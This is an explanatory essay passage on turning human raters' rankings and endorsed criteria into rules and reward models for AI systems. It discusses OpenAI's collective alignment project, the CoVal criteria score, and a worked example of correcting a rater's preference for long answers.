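OpenAI has tried to use people's rankings to revise a written set of rules. In *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people from 19 countries ranked four responses to each of several prompts on sensitive subjects. OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same responses by applying the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, and compared the two sets of rankings.

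People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI cautions that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably affected how it read the Spec, so some of the agreement may come from that training.

The company then inferred possible rules from the disagreements in two ways. In one, a reasoning model proposed changes to the Spec and kept those that brought its rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. Internal reviewers adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility.

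OpenAI did not show participants the final proposals. It acknowledges that its interpretation may not match what they meant, and that finding out would require asking them. The project went from labels to inferred rules and then to company policy without checking whether participants endorsed the rules. Skipping that check matters more if the process becomes routine, and OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is investing in this kind of public feedback.

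A second project came closer to asking annotators whether they endorse rules inferred from their choices. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) released criteria collected in the same study. After ranking the responses to a prompt, participants rated six criteria for judging them from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this). They could also write and rate their own criteria. These ratings are a form of endorsement, because participants were saying what a response should do. But each set of criteria applied to a single prompt, and nobody had inferred the criteria from the participant's own rankings.

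The researchers turned the criteria into a score. Each criterion that a response satisfies adds

average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

and they divide the total by the highest achievable score. A criterion that 16 people rated counts twice as much as one with the same average rating from a single person. They also made a shorter version that keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt.

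On the original responses, the full set of criteria agreed with the crowd's overall ranking on 61% of pairs and the short set on 58%, compared with 50% for guessing. The same people were judging the same responses, so either they ranked by things the criteria missed or the scoring lost much of what they meant. Some participants may also have rated criteria without much thought.

Agreement was 75% and 76% in a follow-up with 982 people and new responses. Hitzig and colleagues warn against comparing these figures with the earlier ones, because the responses differed. One of the three responses to each prompt had also been rewritten to include things from the criteria. Individual people chose the higher-scoring response only a little over 60% of the time.

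The criteria make disagreements easier to examine. If someone objects to a criterion requiring models to encourage parents to express unconditional love, the researchers can remove it and see whether the ranking of models changes. It is harder to contest a single standard in a reward model trained on labels.

However, training on endorsed criteria could bring back the preference for length, because people can reject the rule "prefer the longer" and still endorse a dozen criteria that each make an answer longer. For a question about universal basic income, participants wanted evidence from trials, arguments on both sides, historical examples and a brief introduction to the idea. Hitzig and colleagues note that an answer that met every criterion would be too long, and that a model trained on the score might learn to work through a checklist.

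### Setting the length weight to zero

The most direct way to follow the invented rater's principle is to remove length from the model. The rater's labels gave length a weight L of 1.41 and accuracy a weight A of 0.79. When the longer answer is the less accurate one, the predicted chance of choosing the accurate answer is

σ(A − L) = σ(0.79 − 1.41) ≈ 0.35

With L set to zero, it becomes

σ(0.79) ≈ 0.69

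This is a correction if length misled the rater, who would then want the accurate answer to win more often.

It is a mistake if the whole 1.41 comes from the rater rewarding completeness. For such a rater, the right prediction is still 0.35 when a complete answer with a small error competes with a short, correct one. It should be 0.69 only when the extra length is padding. A model with no measure of completeness will predict 0.69 in both cases and discard a preference that the rater never rejected.

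The developer could avoid this by first separating length from completeness, then removing only the weight that still belongs to length.

Even as a correction, setting the length weight to zero weakens predictions on the 60 easy pairs, where the longer answer is also the more accurate. The predicted chance of choosing that answer falls from 90% to 69%. The original fit attributed much of the rater's success on those pairs to length, and removing the length weight doesn't increase the weight on accuracy.

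### Comparing the options

The developer has several alternatives to deleting a weight. The table applies them to the same 100 labels.

| What the developer does | Length weight | Accuracy weight | Accurate answer chosen when it is longer | Accurate answer chosen when it is shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the labels | 1.41 | 0.79 | 90% | 35% |
| Uses "length should not count" as a prior | 0.87 | 0.70 | 83% | 46% |
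| Sets the length weight to zero | 0 | 0.79 | 69% | 69% |
| Sends the 26 disputed labels back, and the rater reverses 18 | 0.41 | 1.79 | 90% | 80% |
| Reverses all 26 to fit the rule | 0 | 2.75 | 94% | 94% |

The prior here is a bell curve centred on a length weight of zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.32. The last row uses accuracy alone because the two-weight formula has no finite solution when every conflict has the same outcome.

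Keeping the labels makes sense if the rater objected only to the rule's wording, if the program named the wrong cue, or if the rater stands by the choices after seeing the disputed pairs. The developer would still need to test the reward model on padded answers.

A prior like the one Wojtowicz and colleagues built from people's edits is a compromise, and its influence weakens as labels accumulate. With 1,000 labels in the same proportions, the same prior would raise the 35% only to about 37%. This weakening is sensible if the problem is too few labels. But if the rater has a steady habit they disown, adding labels adds more examples of the habit, which will outweigh the rule. The developer could strengthen the prior to compensate, but at some point that amounts to imposing the rule.

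Reversing every disputed label takes little effort, and Movva and colleagues improved a reward model's safety this way. It works best for rules with few exceptions. In the example, it would override the eight labels that the rater kept after seeing the fact-checks.

Sending the disputed pairs back to the rater preserves those exceptions. Length keeps a small weight of 0.41, which may well represent thoroughness, and accuracy now counts for more than four times as much. This seems the best option when the developer can afford it, but the rater should see more than the 26 labels that break the rule. If a rater changes one label in five on a second look for no particular reason, returning only those 26 would move about five towards accuracy and none away from it. The developer should therefore also return the 14 conflicts in which the rater picked the accurate answer, along with some of the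 easy pairs.

For a large dataset, a sample might be enough. Kleinberg et al. and *Automating Automaticity* both propose collecting considered judgments on a small scale and using them to correct a much larger body of behaviour. Applied to labels, the calculation would be

corrected prediction = prediction from all labels + predicted gap between considered and original judgments

The developer estimates the gap from the sample, using properties such as length, topic and the time the rater took. An imperfect correction can still help. Kleinberg et al. give the example of search engines, which improved their rankings by correcting for people's tendency to click whatever is near the top. But the method can correct only for recorded properties, and it treats the considered judgments as the ones to follow.

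### Who decides when raters disagree

So far the example has had one rater. Suppose instead that 60 of 100 raters reject "prefer the longer" and 40 endorse it. The three roles then lead to different decisions.

If the raters are extending the designers' judgment, the designers decide and can treat disagreement as noise. If the question is factual, a majority is some evidence, but much weaker if the raters share a habit of trusting long answers. Expertise should then matter more than numbers. If the aim is to represent a community's taste, Coyne argues for keeping the proportions, so a 60–40 split should stay 60–40 in the training data instead of being recorded as unanimous. If the raters have authority, a majority vote is the usual starting point, although a minority that loses every vote has a reasonable complaint.

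Coyne recommends separate training pipelines for different qualities. The developer would mostly decide style, since it has a reputation to protect and some right to choose how its product sounds. Training on medication doses would need evidence from people who know the facts. Offensiveness depends on community standards, and a representative group should decide how a model handles political controversy.

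Length seems to be a matter of style, so on this view the developer could overrule all 100 raters. That seems fine for a choice between a chatty tone and a terse one, but it is less convincing when raters accept errors in exchange for thoroughness, because those errors can harm the people who rely on the answers. Coyne recognises that someone still has to weigh the separate qualities against one another, and that the same three roles apply to that decision. For example, doctors could supply evidence about which errors are harmless, while a representative group of patients decides how much detail is worth the risk.

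In its project, OpenAI treated the public's input as evidence but kept the authority to decide. Its reviewers considered risks that participants couldn't see from single conversations, such as mass manipulation, which is a fair reason not to adopt every popular proposal. However, Coyne warns developers against claiming to defer to raters while keeping control, because raters then appear responsible for harm even though they never had the final say. A developer who overrules raters' labels, or the rules they endorse, should therefore say so and explain why.
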